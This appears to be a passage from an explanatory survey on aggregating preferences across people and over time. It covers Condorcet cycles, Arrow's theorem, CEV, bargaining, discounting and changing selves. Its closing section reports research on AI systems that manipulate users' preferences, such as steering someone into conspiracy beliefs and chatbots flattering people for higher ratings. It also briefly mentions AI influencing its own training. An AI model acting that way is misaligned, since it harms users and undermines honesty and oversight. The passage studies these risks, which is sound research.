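The pair's preferences still don't have to contain the gap that Ben's do. The weights may differ between combinations, but if Ana's weight is always more than twice Ben's, the central flat ranks higher in every combination. This doesn't show that such weights are fair.

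Danan and colleagues show that a group may give a member more weight when it uses one of that member's functions than when it uses another. A further condition, linking what the group would do for different sets of members' preferences, rules this out, but it also requires the group to use every combination of its members' functions. They leave open whether a weaker condition could keep each member's weight the same whichever function the group uses and still let the group fill some of the gaps in its preferences.

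McCarthy and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to preferences that may violate continuity as well as completeness. One of their conditions implies that if everyone but Ben is indifferent between two options and Ben has a gap, the group has a gap too. But a strong enough preference in someone else can outweigh Ben's gap. If the central flat's advantage for Ana ran from 3 to 5, the equally weighted sum would run from 1 to 6, so the pair would prefer the central flat.

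Unlike random errors, gaps don't average out in a large group. If the group uses every combination, the widths of its members' ranges add up, so Ana's width of 2 and Ben's width of 3 give a sum with a width of 5. The average for a thousand people like Ben would have a range as wide as his.

### How coherent people form an incoherent group

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is coherent. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) describes the example, in which three voters rank three options in the orders A, B, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. The table shows each vote as +1 or −1. The numbers in brackets are the differences in scores if each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.

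| Voter's ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 (+1) | +1 (+1) | −1 (−2) |
| C, A, B | +1 (+1) | −1 (−2) | +1 (+1) |
| B, C, A | −1 (−2) | +1 (+1) | +1 (+1) |
| Total | +1 (0) | +1 (0) | +1 (0) |

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, but the options tie on total score. On each pair, the voter who disagrees with the majority ranks the two options first and last, so that voter's score difference is twice that of each majority voter. This larger difference offsets the other two when scores are added, but a majority vote counts each voter equally.

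More generally, if each person's strength of preference is a difference between scores, the group's average strength is the difference between the average scores, so averaging can never create a cycle. The cycle appears only when we replace each person's strength of preference with a vote for the option they prefer.

The decomposition into consistent and cyclic parts, described earlier, explains the cycle. Applied to margins, it gives even a consistent ranking a small cyclic part. Because the decomposition is linear, each part of the group's preferences is the sum of the corresponding parts of its members' preferences. For Condorcet's voters, the consistent parts cancel and the cyclic parts all run in the same direction, so the group's preferences are entirely cyclic even though each voter's are eight-ninths consistent by this measure.

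Opposite cycles cancel for the same reason. Suppose the agent with the four flats has a friend with the same HodgeRank scores but the opposite cyclic part. The friend chooses B over A 65 per cent of the time, C over B 65 per cent, and A over C 80 per cent. The average of the two people's margins fits the scores perfectly. In a large group, cycles from personal quirks should mostly cancel like this, but cycles from something everyone notices, such as how a shop displays its goods, will not.

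A common economic measure can produce cycles because the strengths of preference it averages are not always differences in scores. To assess a price change, economists often ask how much each consumer would pay for it, or would need as compensation, and average the answers. The average can form a cycle unless these amounts don't depend on people's wealth, in which case they are differences in scores. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) explain in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that one policy may look better than another when economists compare each with the status quo, but worse when they compare the two directly.

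Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also adapt Harsanyi's approach to people who choose at random. They require the planner to choose one option more often than another if everyone would, and to follow more complicated statements about frequencies on which everyone agrees. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when it acts on a weighted average of the members' random utilities. The planner doesn't have to compare how strongly people feel, but its choices can still form cycles. With equal weights, a planner for Condorcet's three voters would have the same cycle as the agent described earlier that draws one of their rankings at random each time.

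Mossel calculates the chance of a majority cycle among three options when a very large number of voters each pick one of the six rankings at random. The chance is 1 − 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π), or about 8.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single agent who decides each pair by coin toss.

### Arrow's theorem and its approximate versions

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid cycles. His independence condition, which differs from the independence axiom for lotteries, requires the group's preference between two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only rules that satisfy this condition, respect unanimous preferences and always produce a transitive ranking are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always matches one particular member's.

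Mossel gives a short proof for the case where no member ranks two options as tied and the same rule decides every pair. Suppose the result depends on at least two people, Ana and Ben. Then Ana's vote decides between A and B when everyone else votes a certain way, and Ben's vote decides between B and C when everyone else votes a certain way. Arrow's condition lets us combine these votes in a single election.

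We still have to choose the votes on C against A. Let Ana prefer C to A exactly when she prefers C to B, and let everyone else prefer C to A exactly when they prefer B to A. Then nobody's own votes form a cycle, however Ana votes on A against B and Ben votes on B against C. If the group prefers C to A, Ana can make it prefer A to B and Ben can make it prefer B to C. If the group prefers A to C, Ana can make it prefer B to A and Ben can make it prefer C to B. In both cases, their votes can give the group a cycle.

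Harsanyi's theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's, because adding utilities violates Arrow's condition. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, illustrate this with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. One person gives three options utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank those two options as before.

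Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one set of rankings leads to a cycle. With 20 voters and three options, there are about 3.7 quadrillion sets of rankings, so the theorem does not rule out a fair rule that produces cycles too rarely to matter.

The mathematician Gil Kalai proved that this is impossible for an important class of rules. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, states the result. There are three options, each voter independently picks one of the six rankings at random, and the rule satisfies Arrow's condition. The rule is also balanced, so that each option in a pair has an even chance of winning. If it produces cycles with probability below ε, it differs from some dictatorship with probability below *K*ε, where *K* is a constant that does not depend on the number of voters. (A rule that always reverses one person's ranking counts as a dictatorship here.)

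Mossel's own theorem covers any number of options and drops the requirement of balance. This allows other, unattractive ways to avoid cycles. A rule can sort the options into blocks and always rank one block above another, whatever the voters want. Within a block of two options it can follow any method, but within a larger block one person must dictate the ranking. Mossel proves that any rule that meets Arrow's condition and almost never produces cycles must be close to a rule of this kind.

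The 2009 bound is extremely weak. It guarantees a cycle with probability at least exp(−*C*/ε²¹), where *C* is a constant and ε measures the distance from the degenerate rules. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) improved the bound to one close to the best possible.

The assumptions about voters matter more in practice. Mossel's theorem extends beyond uniformly random rankings, but it still requires that voters choose independently, that every ranking is possible, and that each ranking is as likely as its reverse. So the theorem does not apply to an electorate that leans towards some options. If voters choose independently and each is somewhat more likely to prefer A to B than B to A, and likewise B to C and A to C, majority voting in a large electorate will almost always produce the ranking A, B, C.

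### Giving up transitivity

Brandl and Brandt keep Arrow's condition and drop transitivity instead. They argue that the main reason to want transitive preferences is that transitivity guarantees a best option. When a group can choose a lottery, or divide money or time among its options, weaker conditions are enough to guarantee one.

A function φ represents each person's preferences by assigning a number φ(*p*, *q*) to every pair of lotteries, which is positive when the person prefers *p* to *q*. The function satisfies φ(*q*, *p*) = −φ(*p*, *q*) and is linear in the probabilities of each lottery. For an expected utility maximizer, φ(*p*, *q*) is the difference between the two expected utilities. Other people's preferences may contain cycles.

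Brandl and Brandt then look for rules that treat all members alike, respect unanimity and satisfy Arrow's condition for a wide range of preferences. With at least four options, such a rule exists only if, for every member, φ between two sure options is always 1, 0 or −1. Such a member prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result. With at least five options, the only rule that meets the conditions adds up the members' φ functions. Brandl and Brandt call it pairwise utilitarianism.

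Between sure options, this is majority voting. To compare two lotteries, suppose one outcome is drawn from each and a member is picked at random. The group prefers the lottery whose outcome that member is more likely to prefer. Even when the majorities form a cycle, some lottery is at least as good as every other. For Condorcet's voters, that lottery gives each option a one-in-three chance.

The rule needs only margins, so we can also apply it to the agent with the four flats by treating its repeated choices as votes. The best lottery gives A a chance of 1/3, B a chance of 1/6 and C a chance of 1/2, and never picks D. HodgeRank put C third, but here C gets the largest chance because it usually beats A, the only flat that usually beats B.

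Pairwise utilitarianism also requires the members themselves to have cyclic preferences. Take someone who ranks four prizes *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and consider these lotteries:

- Lottery *p* gives *c* for certain.
- Lottery *q* gives *a* with probability 2/5 and *d* otherwise.
- Lottery *r* gives *b* with probability 3/5 and *d* otherwise.

Lottery *p* gives a better prize than *q* with probability 3/5. Lottery *q* gives a better prize than *r* with probability 0.40 and a worse one with probability 0.36, and *r* gives a better prize than *p* with probability 3/5. This person therefore prefers *p* to *q*, *q* to *r*, and *r* to *p*, although their ranking of the prizes is perfectly coherent. Brandl and Brandt cite Butler and Pogrebna's experiments as evidence that people sometimes choose this way, but the experiments don't show that people should, or that they generally do.

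Ignoring the strength of people's preferences seems a more serious fault. Peitler and Schlag retell a case in which someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Four children get 1,001 toys under the first option and 1,000 under the second. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only the second option cures. Pairwise utilitarianism selects the first option because four of the five children prefer it. Peitler and Schlag's rule can avoid this result, because on each child's scale an extra toy is worth very little compared with survival.

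Brandl and Brandt prove that when the group and its members must all maximize expected utility, a rule that treats everyone alike can satisfy Arrow's condition only if each person sorts the options into good and bad and is indifferent within each class. With at least four options, the only such rule is approval voting, which ranks options by how many people call them good.

### Acting only where people agree

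Some proposals for what advanced AI should do make coherence part of the definition of shared values. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal. Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the current version, in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knows, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would then act on these extrapolated wishes to the extent that they agree across most people.

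LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as explaining that the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that fit together, and keep several possibilities open elsewhere. The word "coherent" doesn't mean that all the wishes will fit together. In Arbital's example, the AI should protect people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want, but leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree on them.

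Arbital also considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer the topping the person would pick from all three, or the one they would enjoy most. It could also let them choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous, or work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences form a cycle. Arbital concedes that what they would ask for might depend on how someone explains the cycle, in which case the helper should use the other approaches. The experiments on people reviewing their own violations suggest that the explanation would often affect the answer.

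Acting only on unanimous preferences is one way around Arrow's theorem. If everyone's ranking is transitive, the preferences they all share are transitive too, and nobody is a dictator. But the group then has no preference between two options if even two people disagree about them. Requiring only most people to agree gives the group more preferences but may bring back the cycles. Two-thirds of Condorcet's voters agree on each preference in their cycle, and with ten options and ten voters, 90 per cent can agree on each preference in a cycle through all ten options.

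Arbital proposes that the strength of preferences should count as well, so that a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could outweigh many who mildly favour it. This requires either a common scale, as in Harsanyi's method, or some form of bargaining. Arbital mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates can use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most.

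Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in one version of the parliament, in which a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If negotiations fail, the others can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1 per cent could therefore demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and rejected random dictatorship as the starting point for negotiations.

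People's extrapolated wishes might also hardly agree on anything. Arbital replies that this would probably mean the designers had extrapolated them in a silly way, since people surely agree that they don't want to be poisoned. That reply is convincing about avoiding disasters, but it gives little reason to expect agreement about much else. It also makes the proposal harder to test, because designers who reject every method that finds no agreement may end up with one that only appears to find some. Arbital itself warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the last one would probably just hide its flaws. It considers the whole proposal far too difficult for a first advanced AI.

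### Bargaining instead of adding

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. One of these goals is to make the others simpler and more systematic, and it has to bargain with them. Such an agent becomes more coherent over time but keeps the agreements its earlier goals reached. Ngo thinks companies and countries can work the same way.

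Ngo draws on a series of essays on geometric rationality, in which Scott Garrabrant argues that the outcome of bargaining need not satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The name refers to geometric averages, which multiply utilities where ordinary averages add them. John Nash's bargaining solution also uses multiplication, since it maximizes the product of the members' gains compared with no deal. Peitler and Schlag point out that no group preference satisfying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can account for this solution.

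Suppose a group is dividing a cake between two people who each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get. If the group adds their utilities with unequal weights, one person gets the whole cake. With equal weights, the group doesn't care how the cake is divided. If the group multiplies their utilities instead, it prefers an equal split, where the product is ½ × ½ = ¼, to giving either person everything, where the product is 0.

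If nobody can cut the cake, a fair coin toss gives each person an expected utility of ½, so the product is again ¼. The group strictly prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which violates independence. Many people would call that preference fair. But once the coin has landed, the product is 0, and the group would prefer to toss again. It could keep tossing forever, or pay for each new toss, unless it sticks to the original agreement.

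Another objection is that a group doesn't need to give up independence to reach a fair deal. If the group can use lotteries, any deal that can't be improved for one person without harming another has the highest weighted sum of utilities for some weights. The members could bargain over the weights once and then choose whatever gives the highest weighted sum. In the cake example, an equal split has the same sum as many other divisions because each person values cake in exact proportion to their share, but people seldom value things that way. If each valued cake by the square root of their share, an equally weighted sum would favour an equal split. However, the members would have reason to misreport their utilities while bargaining over the weights, and anyone who later lost from the agreement would have reason to back out.

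It is also unclear when a bargaining group counts as a single agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. A reviewer of the post suggested testing whether some utility function makes the members' joint decision uniquely best. Two agents that each toss a coin to choose heads or tails can fail this test as a group, because the result is an average of outcomes they could have chosen directly. Each can still pass on its own if it believes the other's choice depends on what it does.

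Ngo describes the proposal as speculative and raises objections to each of its assumptions. Subagents may not understand their situation well enough to bargain. Training may change an AI's goals without giving the subagents any say, although Ngo expects advanced AI systems to find ways to influence their training. Nothing outside the agent enforces its internal agreements, so a later version may break a promise that an earlier, less capable version made. Ngo hopes that agents will keep such promises so that their future selves will keep promises to them, but hasn't shown that they would. One commenter complained that the proposal never explains what a goal is.

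## Preferences that are inconsistent or changing over time

The late sleeper described earlier, who set an alarm to go running, may like running and sleep exactly as much as the night before, and may have changed plans only because the extra hour in bed was now immediate. Or their tastes may have changed so that they no longer like running. Economists can measure how far the first kind of reversal departs from coherence. When tastes change, someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences count.

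### Plans that reverse as the date approaches

Economists study reversed plans using dated rewards, such as £100 in a year. They often assume that a reward *X* after *t* years is worth *X* × *d*(*t*) now, where the discount factor *d*(*t*) is 1 for an immediate reward and usually falls as the delay grows. Under exponential discounting, *d*(*t*) = γᵗ, so each extra year of delay multiplies the value by the same number γ. Only exponential discounting satisfies stationarity, meaning that delaying two rewards by the same amount never changes which one the agent prefers.

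A present-biased agent violates stationarity. Suppose it discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95 per year, but multiplies the value of any delayed reward by a further 0.7. It prefers £120 in two years (worth £75.81 now) to £100 in one year (worth £66.50). A year later, if it still discounts the same way, it values the £100 in full because it is immediate, and the £120 at only £79.80, so it takes the £100.

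### A nearby exponential

To measure how badly an agent violates stationarity, Chambers and Echenique start with two dated rewards that the agent finds equally good, *s* years apart, and bring both forward by *t* years so that the earlier one is immediate. They then ask what the later reward must be multiplied by to make the two equally good again. The answer is

δ(*s*, *t*) = *d*(*s* + *t*)/(*d*(*s*)*d*(*t*)),

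which is always 1 for an exponential discounter. Let ψ be the size of the natural logarithm of δ, ignoring its sign. The theorem says that if the sum

½ψ(*s*, *t*) + ¼ψ(2*s*, 2*t*) + ⅛ψ(4*s*, 4*t*) + …

never exceeds some number Θ, then there is a γ such that the logarithms of *d*(*t*) and γᵗ differ by at most Θ at every date. The proof repeatedly doubles the delays, much as the proof for unknown probabilities doubled the stakes.

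For the agent with a present bias of 0.7, δ is 1/0.7 whenever *s* and *t* are both at least a year. Its logarithm is 0.36, and the weights in the sum add up to 1, so Θ is 0.36. The agent's discount factor at every later date is 0.7 times 0.95ᵗ, so its logarithm differs from that of the exponential 0.95ᵗ by exactly Θ. Someone who chose for the agent using 0.95ᵗ might pick a later reward over an immediate one that the agent values more, but the agent would still value the later reward at least 70 per cent as much.

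Hyperbolic discounting, where *d*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*), has no such limit. A reward loses half its value in the first year of delay but only a tenth of its remaining value in the ninth. As both delays grow, δ grows without bound. Every exponential γᵗ also ends up arbitrarily far from the hyperbolic curve, because γᵗ eventually becomes tiny compared with 1/(1 + *t*) if γ is below 1 and never falls if γ is 1. Over ten years, an exponential with γ = 0.75 stays within a factor of 1.7 of the hyperbolic curve. Over a hundred years, even the best exponential is off by a factor of about 6, so it is a poor substitute in decisions about the distant future.

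Chambers and Echenique also prove that discounting must be exactly exponential under a stricter condition, where *d*(*t*) falls steadily towards zero and the gap between δ and 1 never exceeds a fixed multiple of *d*(*s* + *t*). Present bias fails this condition because its δ stays at 1.43 however long the delays are.

### Consistent people, inconsistent group

A group's plans can also reverse even when each member is consistent. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between rewards they will share. Both discount exponentially, Ana with a yearly factor of 0.5 and Ben with 0.9. Rewards are measured in utility, and the pair values each one by adding Ana's and Ben's discounted values with equal weights.

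| Shared reward | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13.5 in one year | 6.75 | 12.15 | 18.9 |
| 10 in one year | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 13.5 in two years | 3.38 | 10.94 | 14.31 |

As a pair, Ana and Ben prefer 10 now to 13.5 in a year, but they prefer 13.5 in two years to 10 in one year. Ana always prefers the earlier reward and Ben the later one. Distant rewards hardly matter to Ana, so Ben's preference decides their choice when both rewards are far off.

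Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted sum has this bias towards the present if everyone values each period's consumption in the same way but at least two people with positive weight have different discount factors. More generally, they prove that a smooth collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent must be a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. Their definition of time consistency includes stationarity.

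The reason is easiest to see when everyone values consumption in the same way. Stationarity requires the group's discount factor to be the same every year. If the group's utility is a discounted sum over time, respecting unanimous preferences makes it a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But a weighted sum of different exponentials is never exponential, so the group's discount factor changes over time. The pair's yearly discount factor is 0.70 for the first year and 0.76 for the second, and it rises towards Ben's 0.9.

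The pair's preferences are still close to exponential discounting. The average of 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ is always between half of 0.9ᵗ and all of it, so their natural logarithms never differ by more than 0.69. In any finite group, if the most patient member has weight *w*, the group's discount factor for any delay is within a factor of 1/*w* of that member's. But this exponential describes the most patient member's time preferences, which may be quite unlike those of the rest of the group.

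Jackson and Yariv show that if people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give to a payoff *t* periods away is 1/(1 + *t*), which is a hyperbolic curve. An economist who fitted a single representative consumer to this population would find present bias, even though no one in the population has it. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person with several motives could show present bias for the same reason.

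### Fixing the weights at the start

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the theorem combines properties that economists should keep apart. Stationarity concerns preferences held on a single date. Time invariance means that the agent ranks future options the same way on every date. Time consistency, in the usual sense, means that the plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow. Any two of these properties imply the third. Exponential discounters have all three. A group whose members have different discount factors can't have stationarity, but it can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance.

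To do this, the group fixes its members' weights at the start and judges every later choice by how much each member cared about it at the start. If a member starts with weight *w* and has discount factor β, their weight after *t* years is proportional to *w*βᵗ. After one year, Ana's share of the weight falls from 50 to 36 per cent. The pair then values 13.5 a year later at 10.2, more than 10 immediately, so they stick to their plan to wait.

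The drawback is that the impatient members lose their influence. After five years, Ana's share is only 5 per cent, although she cares as much about the present as before. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of twins who inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ada spends her half within ten years while Bertha saves. A planner who ignored the past and gave the twins equal weights again at 70 would transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which seems unfair. Fixing the weights at the start prevents this transfer.

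The example is persuasive because Ada has already enjoyed her share. But Ana's weight shrinks as time passes, whether or not she got her way in the early years. If the first real choice comes in year five, she will have lost her influence without getting anything in return.

Weights also stay fixed only if someone upholds them. Millner and Heal imagine a country whose oil will last for generations, with each generation deciding how much to extract. The people alive at any time will probably weigh up their own opinions afresh, so Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, even though later generations will then reverse earlier plans.

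In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked participants to choose on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the participants made one-off choices between complete plans and could not abandon a plan halfway, so the experiment shows only that they violated stationarity. Millner and Heal also point to a 2014 study of household spending, which rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that shift towards the more patient partner.

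### Earlier and later selves as a population

Fixing the weights at the start means using each person's view of the future at that moment. This is hard to justify if their tastes later change, because the person who has to live with the decision may no longer share that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* focuses on people whose choices over time harm their lasting concerns, and notes that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone who changes so much that they have no lasting concerns.

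The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a population whose utilities can be combined. Every self that would exist in a possible life assigns a utility to that life as a whole. The value of the life is then

*U* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + …,

where *u*₁ is the utility one self assigns to it and the weights α add up to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the person uses only their current beliefs about how likely each life is, because those beliefs should already take earlier evidence into account.

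The present self decides how much weight each self gets, within limits. According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), the present self must normally give every self some weight, but it may ignore one whose values it finds morally abhorrent. It may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices it now benefits from. It may also give less weight to a future self it hardly recognizes as itself.

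Pettigrew tests the proposal on two people deciding whether to adopt a child. Each gives a weight of 3/4 to their present self and 1/4 to their future self.

| Possible life | Utility to present self | Utility to future self in that life | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent: stays child-free | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Happy parent: adopts | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Unhappy parent: stays child-free | 120 | 120 | 120 |
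| Unhappy parent: adopts | 128 | 12 | 99 |

The happy parent now prefers to stay child-free but would come to love being a parent, so the average is higher for adopting. The unhappy parent wants to adopt and, after adopting, would still prefer that to having stayed child-free. Yet the average is higher for staying child-free, because parenthood would make them value their whole life much less.

The second verdict depends on comparing how strongly different selves feel. Suppose we instead rescaled each self's utilities so that its worse life scored 0 and its better life 1, as Peitler and Schlag do for different people. Adopting would then score 1 for every self and rank higher.

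**Adaptive preferences.** Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and police work. Conservation suits her better now, but police work would change her values until it suited her slightly better than conservation does today. Suppose conservation is worth 10 to her throughout, and police work is worth 4 now and 11 once she has adapted. A weighted average of her present and future utilities favours police work only if her future self gets more than 6/7 of the weight. But the happy parent's future self would need only 1/30 of the weight to change the decision. If a change makes someone enthusiastic enough, the average will favour it even if they are strongly against it now.

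**A promise to a former self.** Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Suppose he now values the gift to charity at 10 and the gift to his children at 6, and will later value them at 5 and 10. If he gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his retired self 1/4, the gift to charity scores 8.75 and the gift to his children 7, so he signs. If he reverses the weights once he retires, the gift to his children scores 9 and the gift to charity 6.25, so he wants to back out. Pettigrew accepts that people may weight their selves differently at different times. A chooser must be fair to their other selves, but need not use the weights those selves would choose.

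Having once had a wish is therefore not enough to bind Fernando to it. The same goes for Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics. On Pettigrew's view, she might owe it to her former self to give its wishes some weight if it had made a sacrifice for her, such as saving the money that will pay for her degree.

An agent may reject a change in her preferences before it happens. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would much rather wait. But if she conceived now, she would come to love that particular child and be glad she had not waited. Suppose she now values conceiving at once at 20 and waiting at 80, and would later value life with either child at 100. If we compare the options by a weighted average of her present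 and later values, waiting wins whenever her present values have any weight, because she would love either child equally. But if her love for the child conceived now raised the later value of that option above 280, conceiving now would win with weights of 3/4 on her present values and 1/4 on her later ones, despite her present objection.

Another problem is that the proposal's verdict can change when outcomes are described in more detail, as Pettigrew shows. Pettigrew recommends including everything that any of the person's possible selves would ever care about, but this requires the person to know what someone they have not yet become would care about.

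### Systems that change the preferences they serve

The choice of weights matters even more when someone else can affect which future self a person becomes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an AI system whose actions change both the world and the person it serves. The person's reward function depends on their state of mind, so the designer has to decide which version of that function the system should maximize.

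In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would score this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. In another, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
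|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob, whose later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in bad preferences; turns Derek into an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences; can still make Derek a poet |
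| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows the system to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait; less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it; can still lead the person away from it |
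| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could come to have | Often allows the system only to do nothing |

Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob scores above 0 under real-time reward only when the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases with an irreversible change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if this raises the long-run average reward. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait attracts attention now but destroys trust later, so a system that ignores later effects has an incentive to use it.

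We can also apply Pettigrew's average to Bob, although it is not among the eight objectives. If every self judges the whole sequence of exposures, converting him has positive value once his converted selves have more than half of the total weight. If each moment of his life counts equally, they reach that share in only a few steps. The designer can protect Bob by giving his converted selves little weight, but must then decide that becoming a conspiracy theorist is not a legitimate change.

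Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't make this decision from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers with a different story can make the influence seem desirable. If the system were instead encouraging Bob to take up a sport that he expects to hate but would come to love, most people would be much less worried, even though every reward would be the same.

These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail in practice. But Carroll and colleagues think existing systems already use similar objectives. Training recommender systems to maximize clicks over time resembles optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles optimizing final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering or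 persuading them.

The safest of the eight objectives requires every version of the person to agree. But the more the versions disagree, the less the system can do, just as when a system acts only on what everyone in a group wants. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a system that often does nothing or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose giving up the search for the right version of a person's preferences. They would instead have a general-purpose AI system follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Those standards would still have to cover cases like one Carroll and colleagues describe, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it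 to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. A good human assistant might ask what had changed, or remind her why she made the rule, before placing the order.
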